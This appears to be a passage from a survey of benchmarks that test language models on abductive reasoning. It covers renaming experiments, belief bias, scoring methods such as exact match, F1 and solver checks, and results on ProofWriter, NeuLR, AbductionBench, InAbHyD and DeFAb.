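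Renaming has much less effect when the original words gave no help. Tang and colleagues also renamed the individuals and properties in ProofWriter's deduction items, which combine words at random, so that squirrels need dogs and bears are round. Without worked examples, ChatGPT scored 69.0% on the original items with one-step proofs and 69.1% on the renamed ones. This suggests that randomly composed theories keep models from answering by everyday knowledge fairly well.

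Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, built NeuLR, which has 1,000 items each for deduction, induction and abduction, drawn from ProofWriter and an older set of simple reasoning puzzles. In the abduction items, the model must supply a missing fact. Each name, species and property in NeuLR becomes a prefix plus six random characters, so "Bob is big" might become "NPuF52pT is ADPPT01mx". The prompt explains that NP marks a name, SP a species and ADP a property.

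Xu and colleagues used neutral wording to keep models from relying on background knowledge about the content and to make it harder for them to benefit from popular benchmarks in their training data. Without examples, ChatGPT scored 11.5% on the neutrally worded abductive items and 11.6% on a sample of ProofWriter's abductive items in ordinary words. This fits the result for ProofWriter's deduction items, but accuracy on the ordinary wording was already so low that neutral wording could not have reduced it much.

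### Renaming with newer models

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and T5, the early ChatGPT and the first GPT-4 are all far behind current models. The closest newer tests cover deduction and planning, not abduction, and none includes the leading models of late 2026.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked for the exact state of play after five given moves. They replaced the names in the rules in three ways: with numbered placeholders such as "term1", with random strings, and with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". The table shows how often each model got the whole state right.

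| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Random strings | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially if partly correct states earn credit, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which loses nearly four fifths of its score even with placeholders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss also grows as the task gets longer, from about 9 points after one move to 18 after ten.

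Dictionary words were the hardest for all four models, probably because the words' usual meanings interfered. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports a similar effect on much simpler tasks. In that study, four models, two of them reasoning models, performed significantly worse when given unfamiliar symbols whose form suggested a misleading meaning.

The choice of replacement words can matter more than the choice between words and symbols. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set of replacement names. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated. A model's score on a benchmark that uses only one set of new names could therefore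 depend heavily on which set was chosen.

Replacing words with random strings can fail to disguise a familiar puzzle because its structure stays the same. When QwQ-32B was given Blocksworld in this form, it identified the puzzle, translated the strings back and solved it with about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

Family trees are open to the same objection. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models logic rules with unnamed relations and asked for suitable names. The GPT models named every family relation correctly from the rules alone. A capable model might work out that "r1" in Tang and colleagues' trees means "parent" and use what it knows about families. Models can also supply a meaning that isn't there, as when ChatGPT treated the made-up label "atis" in one of those trees as "artist" and reasoned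 about artistic alliances.

Everyday knowledge can even override the rules a model is given. One of the games in Świechowski and colleagues' collection lacks two commonsense rules about losing goods of one kind when buying another. The two Gemini models played as if those rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing rules when the researchers asked it directly whether the description had mistakes.

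### Belief bias in abduction

People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, whether or not the logic is sound. Psychologists call this belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises several studies that found the same tendency in language models, on syllogisms and other forms of deduction.

Abe et al. tested abduction with 216 items, which they made by putting 27 sets of three terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", into eight patterns. Each item has a rule, an observation and three options: a hypothesis, its negation, and "Neither is a good explanation". In one item, the rule is that all people who had a fun time are smiling, and the observation is that these people are smiling. The right answer is that they had a fun time.

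In half the items, the right answer is "neither". One rule in the set is that everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that these cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but this doesn't explain why they were made there.

Abe et al. then labelled each item by how its rule relates to common belief. The rule agrees with common belief in 66 items, like the one about smiling, contradicts it in 66, like the one about the restaurant, and does neither in 84. The table shows accuracy for each label.

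| Model and prompt | Rule agrees with belief | Rule contradicts belief | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 31.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 47.0% | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 42.4% | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 45.5% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, eight examples | 74.2% | 72.7% | 78.6% |

All four models did worst on rules that contradict common belief, and Abe et al. conclude that belief bias occurs in abduction too. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because GPT-4's 12-point gap is a difference of 31 correct answers to 23, which could easily be due to chance. The four models also answered the same items, so their results aren't independent.

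Whether a rule is believable also depends on whether it uses "All" or "No". Each set of terms appears in rules of both kinds, and changing "All people who had a fun time are smiling" to "No people who had a fun time are smiling" makes a believable rule unbelievable. When a rule or observation contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 chose the negated hypothesis in 68% of cases, although that hypothesis was correct in only 17%. Some of the apparent belief bias may therefore be difficulty with negation.

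A bigger weakness in the results, unrelated to belief, is that GPT-4 without examples never chose "neither" in the 108 items where that was the correct answer. Always answering "neither" would have scored 50%, more than any model managed except Llama 3 70B with examples. That model's belief gap also almost disappeared, which suggests that some of the bias came from not understanding the task. Abe et al. posted the study in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning, so the study doesn't show how biased current reasoning models are.

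A sounder design makes belief useless as a clue. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), does this for deduction. It has 960 syllogisms in four balanced groups (valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, and so on), so judging by plausibility alone gives no advantage. The score also penalises any effect of believability, or content effect (CE):

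Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

If believability makes no difference, the content effect (CE) is zero and the score equals the accuracy. A CE of 1 cuts the score by about 41%. Because the penalty is steepest near zero, small random differences between the groups can lower the score a lot, so it is better to report accuracy and CE alongside the score.

An equivalent test for missing facts would vary independently whether a candidate fact sounds plausible and whether it completes the proof. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a convenient method to produce such items for deduction, filling each logical template with words that make it agree with common sense, contradict it or mean nothing.

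### Testing a new benchmark for shortcuts

The following checks use only the item generator, a solver and a model to test.

1. Write a few guessing programs and score them. They might always answer "None", copy the last condition of a rule that ends in the target, name the property that appears in most of those rules, or pick the word closest in meaning to the target. If one of them beats chance by a wide margin, change the generator.
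2. Delete the rules and score the model on the facts and target alone. If it still does well, the items don't test rule-following.
3. Make pairs of items that differ in one sentence and have different answers. In the squirrel item, replacing "The squirrel is kind" with "The squirrel is smart" changes the missing fact from "smart" to "kind". Give credit only if the model gets both right.
4. Rename everything, including relations, in several ways: nonsense words, random strings, and real words in the wrong places. Use several sets of names for each, keep the notation the same, and report the range as well as the average. DeFAb, a benchmark covered in a later section, also tests several wordings.
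5. Read some reasoning traces from the renamed items to see whether the model has recognised a known puzzle or made up meanings for the symbols.
6. Test any model that has trained on the benchmark on structures it has not seen, including easier ones. A model that follows the rules should not get worse when the distractor rules disappear.
7. Compare scores item by item across versions, and use enough items that a difference of eight answers doesn't decide the result.

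## Scoring answers and comparing models

In the item about Dax from an earlier section, the target "Dax is slow" follows from the theory if we add "Dax is grey", "Dax is old" or "Dax is tired". If an answer must not contradict the theory, only "Dax is grey" and "Dax is old" remain. A model that replies only "Dax is grey" has given a correct missing fact, but it can score 0, 1 or something in between, depending on how the researchers mark it.

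### One reply, five scores

| Scoring method | How it works | Score for "Dax is grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to one reference | Compares the reply with a single stored answer | 1 if the stored answer is "Dax is grey", 0 if it is "Dax is old" |
| Exact match to the answer set | Requires every correct answer and no wrong ones | 0 |
| F1 | Gives partial credit for an incomplete or partly wrong list | 0.50 with three correct answers, 0.67 with two |
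| Solver check | Adds the fact to the theory and tests whether the target follows | Pass |
| Language model as judge | Asks a second model whether the reply is right | Depends on the reference and the judge's instructions |

F1 combines precision, the share of given answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

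The reply contains no wrong answers, so its precision is 1. If there are three correct answers, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.50. If there are two correct answers, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 1/1.5 = 0.67. The designer's decision about consistency therefore changes the score of a reply that is correct either way.

Exact match to one reference is fair when an item has only one correct answer, as in AbductionRules. F1 and exact match to the whole set of answers are fair only if the prompt asks for every answer and the answer key is complete. The key for the printed ProofWriter item about Dave lists "smart" and "young" but omits "white". A model that gave all three would score 2/3 on precision, 0.80 on F1 and 0 on exact match to the whole set.

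The solver check needs no answer key, so gaps in the key don't affect it. It must reject the target itself and any new rules, and it must limit the reply to one fact, because a model could otherwise list all 16 possible facts about Dax and be sure of including a correct one. Under F1, the full list scores only 0.32. A single test also can't confirm the answer "None", because that requires testing every candidate. Young and colleagues suggested checking answers by deduction as future work in 2022, but most published scores on these collections still come from comparison with a key.

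A judge model can recognise a right answer in unusual wording, so it is useful for scoring free-form explanations. When it scores missing facts, however, it makes errors that a solver avoids. A judge instructed to compare the reply with the reference "Dax is grey" will probably reject "Dax is old", which is also correct.

### Wording errors and near misses

Exact match also marks answers wrong for small slips in wording, and a solver can't test a reply until a program has turned it into a formula. Young and colleagues therefore scored their models three times, distinguishing lossless from lossy errors. A lossless error leaves no doubt about the intended answer. Their examples include "The dog is is is is is small" and calling Bob "the bobster". A lossy error garbles the individual but keeps the right property. They accepted lossy errors too, because the answer in AbductionRules is always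 about the same individual as the target.

The allowances matter most when a model trained on one vocabulary takes a test in the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exact match | Allowing lossless errors | Allowing lossy errors too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, rephrased | People, rephrased | 0% | 34.4% | 66.4% |
| Animals, distractors | People, distractors | 0% | 36.5% | 62.7% |
| People, rephrased | Animals, rephrased | 0% | 0.9% | 39.6% |
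| People, distractors | Animals, distractors | 0% | 0% | 15.8% |

When the vocabulary was familiar, the two allowances together added less than two percentage points. The errors therefore come mostly from unfamiliar names and formats.

Any benchmark can safely accept answers with lossless errors, but it can accept lossy ones only if it is always clear which individual is meant. In a ProofWriter item that Xu and colleagues print, the target is "The cat likes the squirrel" and the missing fact is "The bear likes the cat". If a reply garbled the word "bear", a grader could not tell who likes the cat.

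Some studies give partial credit for overlapping words or characters instead, which can make wrong answers look nearly right. *Wiring the 'Why'*, the survey by Salimi and colleagues, reports both these scores and exact accuracy. On AbductionRules, the small model Qwen2.5 3B got 20.0% of answers right but had a word-overlap F1 of 73.6. If the correct answer is "The squirrel is smart", then "The squirrel is furry" gets an F1 of 75 because three of its four words match. A model that always named the right animal but the wrong property would get about the same F1 as Qwen2.5 3B.

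The survey measures near misses on NeuLR by character similarity, and text that the answers share inflates these scores too. In a typical answer such as "NPuF52pT is ADPPT01mx", 15 of the 21 characters are the name, the word "is" with its spaces, and the prefix that marks every property. An answer that gets all six random characters of the property wrong still scores about 71% similarity. Salimi and colleagues infer from the high similarity scores that near misses are common on NeuLR. That may be true, but the scores would be high even if it weren't.

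### A model trained for the task

Tafjord and colleagues got the best scores on ProofWriter's abduction sets by fine-tuning the largest version of T5, with 11 billion parameters, on the training portion of D3-Ab, roughly 24,000 questions. On the test portion, the model gave the complete answer set for 94.5% of questions, with an F1 of 97.4. On D5-Ab, which it was not trained on, it scored 93.5% and 97.3.

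They also measured how often the model found a correct answer at each proof depth. Proof depth is the number of successive rules in the proof that the missing fact completes.

| Proof depth | D3-Ab: correct answers | D3-Ab: share found | D5-Ab: correct answers | D5-Ab: share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,813 | 98.5% | 4,731 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 96.2% | 1,986 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 688 | 90.3% | 915 | 92.8% |
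| 4 | 153 | 75.8% | 330 | 82.7% |
| 5 | 19 | 36.8% | 96 | 78.1% |
| "None" | 2,155 | 97.7% | 2,170 | 97.7% |

Recall falls with depth in both sets, so deeper answers are clearly harder to find. The drop to 36.8% is much less certain, because it comes from finding 7 of 19 answers, and several of those could come from the same theory. The model found 75 of 96 answers at that depth in D5-Ab, which makes 82 of 115, or 71%, across the two sets.

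The high overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. Few answers require many steps of inference, and the model nearly always recognised when the answer was "None". Its skill transferred unevenly to theories written by people. It scored perfectly on the simple theories about birds, but on one of the sets about electrical circuits it got 62% of answer sets completely right, with an F1 of 64. Tafjord and colleagues conclude that the task is only partly solved.

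### General models with one direct prompt

In April 2026 Salimi and colleagues tested general-purpose models on all three collections without training the models on them. They used one fixed prompt per collection, instructing the model to output only the missing fact or facts, without explanation. On AbductionRules and NeuLR, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the one reference answer.

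| Model | AbductionRules | NeuLR | ProofWriter, complete set | ProofWriter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 70.8% | 21.5% | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 52.4% | 14.0% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.4% | 45.6% | 5.2% | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 42.8% | 7.5% | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.8% | 43.2% | 9.7% | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.3 |

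The ProofWriter F1 measures the overlap between the facts a model lists and the facts in the key, as the survey's glossary defines it. One caption in the survey wrongly describes it as a score for generating proofs, but models aren't prompted to write proofs. Models can rank differently by F1 than by how often they complete the set of facts. GPT-4o completes the set almost twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B but has a lower F1.

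GPT-5.4 scores 99.6% on AbductionRules and 21.5% on ProofWriter, although both test whether a model can infer missing facts. Salimi and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the number of correct answers per question. On AbductionRules the answer is one short fact, but on ProofWriter a model must give every correct fact. If a model had a 90% chance of finding each correct fact, independently of the others, it would find all the facts in a set of five only 59% of the time.

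The sample makes the scores even harder to compare. It has 400 questions from D5-Ab, 80 at each depth from 1 to 5, so 40% are at depth 4 or 5. In the full D5-Ab test portion, only about 5% of the missing facts are that deep. Deep questions also tend to have more answers, since a fact that starts a chain of five rules makes four other facts along the chain correct too. The sample also seems to leave out questions with the answer "None", on which the fine-tuned model did very well. The 21.5% and the fine-tuned model's 93.5% on D5-Ab are therefore scores on different tests.

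The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because F1 gives credit for incomplete sets and GPT-5.4 still reaches only 61.6. The direct prompt is probably another part of it. A question at depth 5 takes several steps of backward search, and the prompt leaves the model no room to write them down. AbductionRules questions need much less working because every proof is one step long.

NeuLR lies in between. It counts only one answer as correct, but its items need up to five steps and its names are random strings. It may also mark some correct answers wrong, because its abductive items come from ProofWriter, where any one of several missing facts would usually complete a chain of several rules. Unless Xu and colleagues kept only items with a single solution, some of the 29% of GPT-5.4's answers marked wrong on NeuLR would pass a solver check.

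### AbductionBench

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) combines 27 existing datasets into one test suite covering ten domains, from medicine to cybersecurity. In 21 datasets the model gets all the evidence at once, in five it has to ask for evidence, and in one it receives the evidence in stages. AbductionRules is not in the suite, which excludes datasets that current models have saturated.

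Three of the datasets, ProofWriter, NeuLR and UniADILR-HGc, deal directly with missing facts. UniADILR-HGc is one of two versions of UniADILR, a 2025 collection by Sheng and others with separate parts for abduction, deduction and induction. The researchers scored answers on ProofWriter and UniADILR-HGc by exact match. On NeuLR, a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each reply with the reference. The researchers gave every model each item three times with a direct prompt and three times with a prompt to reason step by step in writing, then averaged the scores over the three runs for each prompt.

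| Model | ProofWriter: direct | ProofWriter: step by step | UniADILR-HGc: direct | UniADILR-HGc: step by step | NeuLR: direct | NeuLR: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 37.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 54.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 34.0% | 59.3% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
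| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3% | 17.3% | 40.0% | 2.7% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 16.0% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 7.3% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 37.3% |

The NeuLR columns support the idea that models can do better than their scores with a direct prompt suggest. Written reasoning raises the average from 39% to 62%, and with it the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model matches models many times its size. On ProofWriter, written reasoning raises the average from 29% to 40%, and seven of the eight models improve.

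On UniADILR-HGc, by contrast, the average falls from 32% to 24%. Salimi and colleagues count this as a case of written reasoning hurting open-ended hypothesis generation, but the scoring could also explain the drop. Gemma 4 E4B falls from 40.0% to 2.7% under exact match, and it may have stopped finding the answers or started wording them differently. Checking the answers with a solver or rereading the replies could show which happened.

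Each dataset contributes only 50 items, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The ProofWriter scores of the three models at the top of the table are too close to rank them. The Qwen results with written reasoning are even less reliable, because many runs did not finish and the scores exclude them. Qwen 3.5 27B has the highest ProofWriter score in the table, 59.3%, but its score had a standard deviation of 23 points across repeated runs.

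The rise from GPT-5.4's 21.5% on ProofWriter to around 40% here also can't be read as seven months of progress, because the survey used a sample weighted towards deep proofs and required the complete set. On NeuLR, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 58.7% with a direct prompt, lower than GPT-5.4's 70.8% despite the newer version number. The models, samples and markers differ, and the eight models in AbductionBench don't include the leading ones of late 2026.

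In the rest of the suite, models were much better at recognising explanations than producing them. On ART, the everyday-story dataset, they averaged 84.5% when choosing between explanations and 38.2% when writing their own. Missing-fact items are the harder kind because the model gets no list to choose from. In the dataset that presents evidence in instalments, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack. They named the same group at every turn in 78.5% of episodes, and corrected a wrong first answer by the final turn in only 7 of 400 episodes.

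### Why GPT-4 scored 40% and GPT-4o 95%

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 40% of AbductionRules items correctly. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 95.2% correctly. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The true rate is roughly 30% to 50% given the 100 items Xu and colleagues used, and roughly 92% to 97% given the survey's 250.

GPT-4o's being a later model doesn't explain much either. Both studies also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 42% in one and 68.0% in the other. It did slightly better than GPT-4 under Xu and colleagues' procedure, but was 27 points behind GPT-4o in the survey. A test of finding missing facts should show a clear gap between models of such different strength.

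The survey's prompt states that the query can't yet be proved and requires exactly one missing fact that would make it provable. Xu and colleagues ask for "a short explanation for the given context and observation", which someone could reasonably answer with a general account of the situation. In their printed example, the observation is that Dave is rough and the missing fact is that he is sad. ChatGPT replied with a paragraph attributing Dave's roughness to his "perceived badness, sadness, and poor state". The reply includes all three conditions of the right rule but doesn't identify which one is missing.

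Their prompt for ProofWriter is more explicit, asking for "a short missing fact", and the gap reverses there. GPT-4 scored 35% in their study, while GPT-4o completed 14.0% of answer sets in the survey. Producing one acceptable fact is much easier than producing a complete set.

The remaining difference is how the answers were marked. The survey used exact match, while Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Judging by meaning should normally be more generous, so it should have raised GPT-4's score. But another result suggests that something went wrong in the automatic runs. On the ART task with two options, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4 scored 37%. All four models that Xu and colleagues marked this way scored between 28% and 39%, with or without step-by-step prompts. Graduate students marked three older models by hand, and those scored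 between 74% and 81% on the same task with no worked examples. In the survey, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% on this task and GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

Xu and colleagues checked the judge against human markers on 300 samples and found good agreement, so the problem may be in the labels or in how the program read the replies. Whatever the cause, the 40% isn't a reliable measure of GPT-4's ability to find missing facts. The 95.2% is better evidence because the prompt was clear and each item had one right answer, though that figure covers only the animal items.

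### Is abduction harder than deduction?

Salimi and colleagues' survey also pools published results, with median accuracies of 79.96% for deduction, 42.50% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. When they paired results for the same model and method, most pairs showed high accuracy on deduction but less than 50% on abduction. They take this to suggest that abduction requires abilities that deduction doesn't, but advise caution because few experiments test the same models on several kinds of reasoning.

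The results come from three studies that used very different material: Sheng and others (2025), Dougrez-Lewis and others (2025), and Xu and others. Sheng and others tested all three kinds of reasoning within UniADILR, so their study is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Their models range from T5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4, so the results are old. Dougrez-Lewis and others took deductive and abductive cases from fact-checking datasets.

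In three of Xu and colleagues' five deductive datasets, the model chooses between labels such as true and false, whereas in three of their four abductive datasets it writes an answer. GPT-4's 59% on one true-or-false dataset counts as better than its 40% on AbductionRules, even though guessing would score about 50% on the first and almost nothing on the second.

The pool also includes the doubtful scores from the previous section. Xu and colleagues contribute 32 abduction results, covering four models, four datasets and two prompts. Eight of these are the below-chance scores on ART, and another eight are from AbductionRules. None of these 16 scores is above 50%, but how far they lower the median depends on the rest of the pool.

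The order of difficulty among deduction, induction and abduction can change with the test material. Induction is the hardest in the pooled results, but on NeuLR, without worked examples, Google's chatbot Bard scored 96.0% on induction, 87.4% on deduction and 7.6% on abduction. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also did best on induction, while ChatGPT did far better on deduction than on induction or abduction. NeuLR removes the influence of familiar words, but the length of the reasoning still varies, with two steps for deductive items, three for inductive items and one to five for abductive items.

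A fairer comparison of deduction and abduction would use the same theories, model and form of answer. Tafjord and colleagues' work on ProofWriter comes close. They trained T5 to list everything that follows from an open-world theory (deduction) and, separately, to list every missing fact for a target (abduction). On questions like those in training, the complete list was right 95.5% of the time for deduction and 94.5% for abduction. On the D5 theories, deduction fell to 48.9% while abduction stayed at 93.5%. The likely reason is the length of the lists, since a D5 theory implies about nine statements on average and a D5-Ab question has about one missing fact. When Tafjord and colleagues had a model derive the implications one at a time, deduction on D5 rose to 94.8%.

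## Tasks with exceptions, general rules and several missing pieces

Many explanations need more than a single missing fact. Several observations may call for several hypotheses, the missing piece may be a general rule, or a rule may have an unwritten exception. Three recent benchmarks cover these cases and still let a program check the answers. InAbHyD, introduced in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025), scores how simply a model explains a list of observations. In *DeFAb* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), models must restore pieces removed from theories whose rules can have exceptions. In *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026), they must find a single formula that picks out the exceptions in several small worlds.

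| Task | What the model gets | What it must produce | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InAbHyD | A tree of kinds and some observations | Rules, facts or both | Every observation follows, with as few assumptions as possible |
| DeFAb, Level 1 | A theory without one of its facts | A fact | The target follows |
| DeFAb, Level 2 | A theory without one of its rules | A rule, chosen from a list | The target follows |
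| DeFAb, Level 3 | A theory that makes a wrong prediction | An exception to a rule | The wrong prediction disappears and the others remain |
| ABD | Several worlds that break a rule | A formula defining the exceptions | The rule holds for everything else in every world, with few exceptions |

### Explaining several observations economically

Each InAbHyD item describes a tree of kinds with made-up names and some individuals that belong to them. In one example, sorples are dropants and dropants are gompers. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The model has to explain these observations, and the best answer is the rule "Every gomper is rainy".

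In other items, the missing piece is a rule that places one kind under another, such as "Dalpists are rompuses". Only in the membership items is it a fact. In one of these, Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. Gergits are rainy, and they are also dalpists, which are liquid and brown, so "Pamela is a gergit" explains all three observations. Larger items mix the three types, and solving them takes several hypotheses together, whereas each fact in a ProofWriter answer set is enough by itself.

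Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that accounts for the evidence. Sun and Saparov turn it into a score. Let H be the model's set of hypotheses, H* the most economical set, and n(h) the number of observations that have a proof using hypothesis h. Then

Quality = [Σ n(h) / |H|, over h in H] ÷ [Σ n(h) / |H*|, over h in H*].

The numerator is the average number of observations that each of the model's hypotheses helps to explain, and the denominator is the same average for the best set. For the gomper item, the denominator is 3 because one rule explains all three observations. Every answer in the following table explains all the observations, but the last three include unnecessary assumptions.

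| Answer | Observations each hypothesis explains | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Every gomper is rainy; every dropant is rainy | 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Every dropant is rainy; Angela is rainy | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| David is rainy; Brian is rainy; Angela is rainy | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

A model actually gave the second answer. Its extra rule is harmless but redundant, and lowers the score by only 0.17. The last answer just repeats the observations. The condition f ≠ Q rules this out in single-fact tasks, but InAbHyD allows it and gives it a low score.

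The quality score needs a second measure because an answer could have a high average while leaving some observations unexplained. Weak accuracy is the share of answers from which every observation follows. Strong accuracy is the share that also match the most economical set. To validate the quality score, Sun and Saparov had three people with graduate-level science or engineering degrees choose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule of thumb based on length and 33% for guessing.

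They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3 70B and the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4. The items grow quickly with the height of the tree. At height 1 they contain 9 statements and need 3 hypotheses on average, and at height 4 about 47 statements and 6.6 hypotheses. Accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for all the models in the main comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, every model still had a weak accuracy of at least 20%, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

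GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B at every height. On small trees, their weak accuracy was often close to perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower. Strong accuracy also fell faster as the trees grew. A solver check that only tested whether the observations follow would not have shown this difference.

InAbHyD also allows a direct comparison between missing facts and missing rules. On height-4 items that need one hypothesis, Gemma 3 27B's weak accuracy was nearly 50% when the answer was a fact about membership and around 10% when it was a rule placing one kind under another. Sun and Saparov suggest that the fact is easier to infer because a model only has to find a kind with the observed property, without working out how the kinds are related.

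After reading 200 responses, they describe four common errors:

- Reversing a rule: "Rompuses are dalpists" instead of "Dalpists are rompuses".
- Adding a rule that another hypothesis makes unnecessary, as in the gomper item.
- Repeating an observation as its own explanation.
- Naming something that isn't in the item, as in "Mary is a dolphant", where the item mentions no dolphants. The name usually comes from a worked example in the prompt.

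The dolphant error resembles an invented fact, but the model offers the statement openly as a hypothesis. The trouble is that it explains nothing.

### Rules with exceptions

All the rules so far have been strict, meaning they have no exceptions. Most everyday rules do have them. For example, bears hibernate, but polar bears generally don't. A rough generalization that permits exceptions is called a default rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inference from such generalizations *defeasible reasoning*.

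With default rules, a new fact can invalidate a proof as well as complete one. Someone who knows only that an animal is a bear may conclude that it hibernates, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that it is a polar bear. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tests it by revealing facts one at a time and checking whether models revise their conclusions when they should and keep them otherwise. DeFAb requires models to supply the missing piece themselves.

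A DeFAb theory contains facts, strict rules, default rules, exceptions and a list of which rules take priority over others. A default rule's conclusion stands if the rule's conditions hold and no competing rule blocks it. A competing rule has no effect if its conditions fail or if a rule with higher priority overrides it.

Cooper and Velasquez illustrate the levels with a theory about bears. The grizzly, black bear and polar bear are bears. The polar bear lives in the Arctic, hunts seals and is active in winter. All bears are mammals, and bears hibernate by default. An exception for Arctic bears that hunt seals takes priority over this default.

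- Level 1 removes the fact that the grizzly is a bear. The target is "The grizzly hibernates". "The grizzly is a mammal" is a tempting wrong answer, but the default rule applies only to bears.
- Level 2 removes the rule that bears hibernate. The model has to pick it from a list of about six candidate rules.
- Level 3 removes the exception. The theory now predicts that the polar bear hibernates, although the polar bear is active in winter. The model has to write an exception that fixes this.

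In DeFAb, only Level 1 is a missing-fact task, and the main test set has no Level 1 items. It has 374 Level 2 items and 35 Level 3 items, on biology, law and materials science. The main results therefore don't show how much harder it is to find a rule than a fact.

At Level 3, a good exception removes the wrong prediction and nothing else. Write D for the theory, Exp(D) for everything it supports, α for the observation it gets wrong, and r for the new exception. The exception is conservative if

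Exp(D ∪ {r, α}) ⊇ Exp(D) \ {¬α}.

In words, everything the theory supported before must still follow, except the prediction that proved false. Cooper and Velasquez use this condition in a five-step score, shown here with answers to the bear item.

| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the wrong prediction in place, or is unreadable | "Bears hibernate." |
| 0.25 | Removes the prediction with something other than a rule | "The polar bear does not hibernate." |
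| 0.5 | Removes correct predictions too | "Bears do not hibernate." |
| 0.75 | Removes only the wrong prediction, but states no priority | "Arctic bears that hunt seals do not hibernate." |
| 1 | Also states that the exception takes priority | The same rule, with priority over "Bears hibernate." |

A plain fact about the polar bear earns only a quarter of the credit because it wouldn't cover the next Arctic bear.

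The tests covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each model was given a direct prompt and a prompt to reason step by step. Guessing would score 16.7% at Level 2.

| Model | Level 2: direct | Level 2: step by step | Level 3: direct | Level 3: step by step | Level 3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B) | 73.7% | 71.4% | 37.1% | 92.9% | 65.0% |
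| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3% | 52.3% | 23.6% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.9% | 70.4% | 0.8% | 27.6% | 14.2% |

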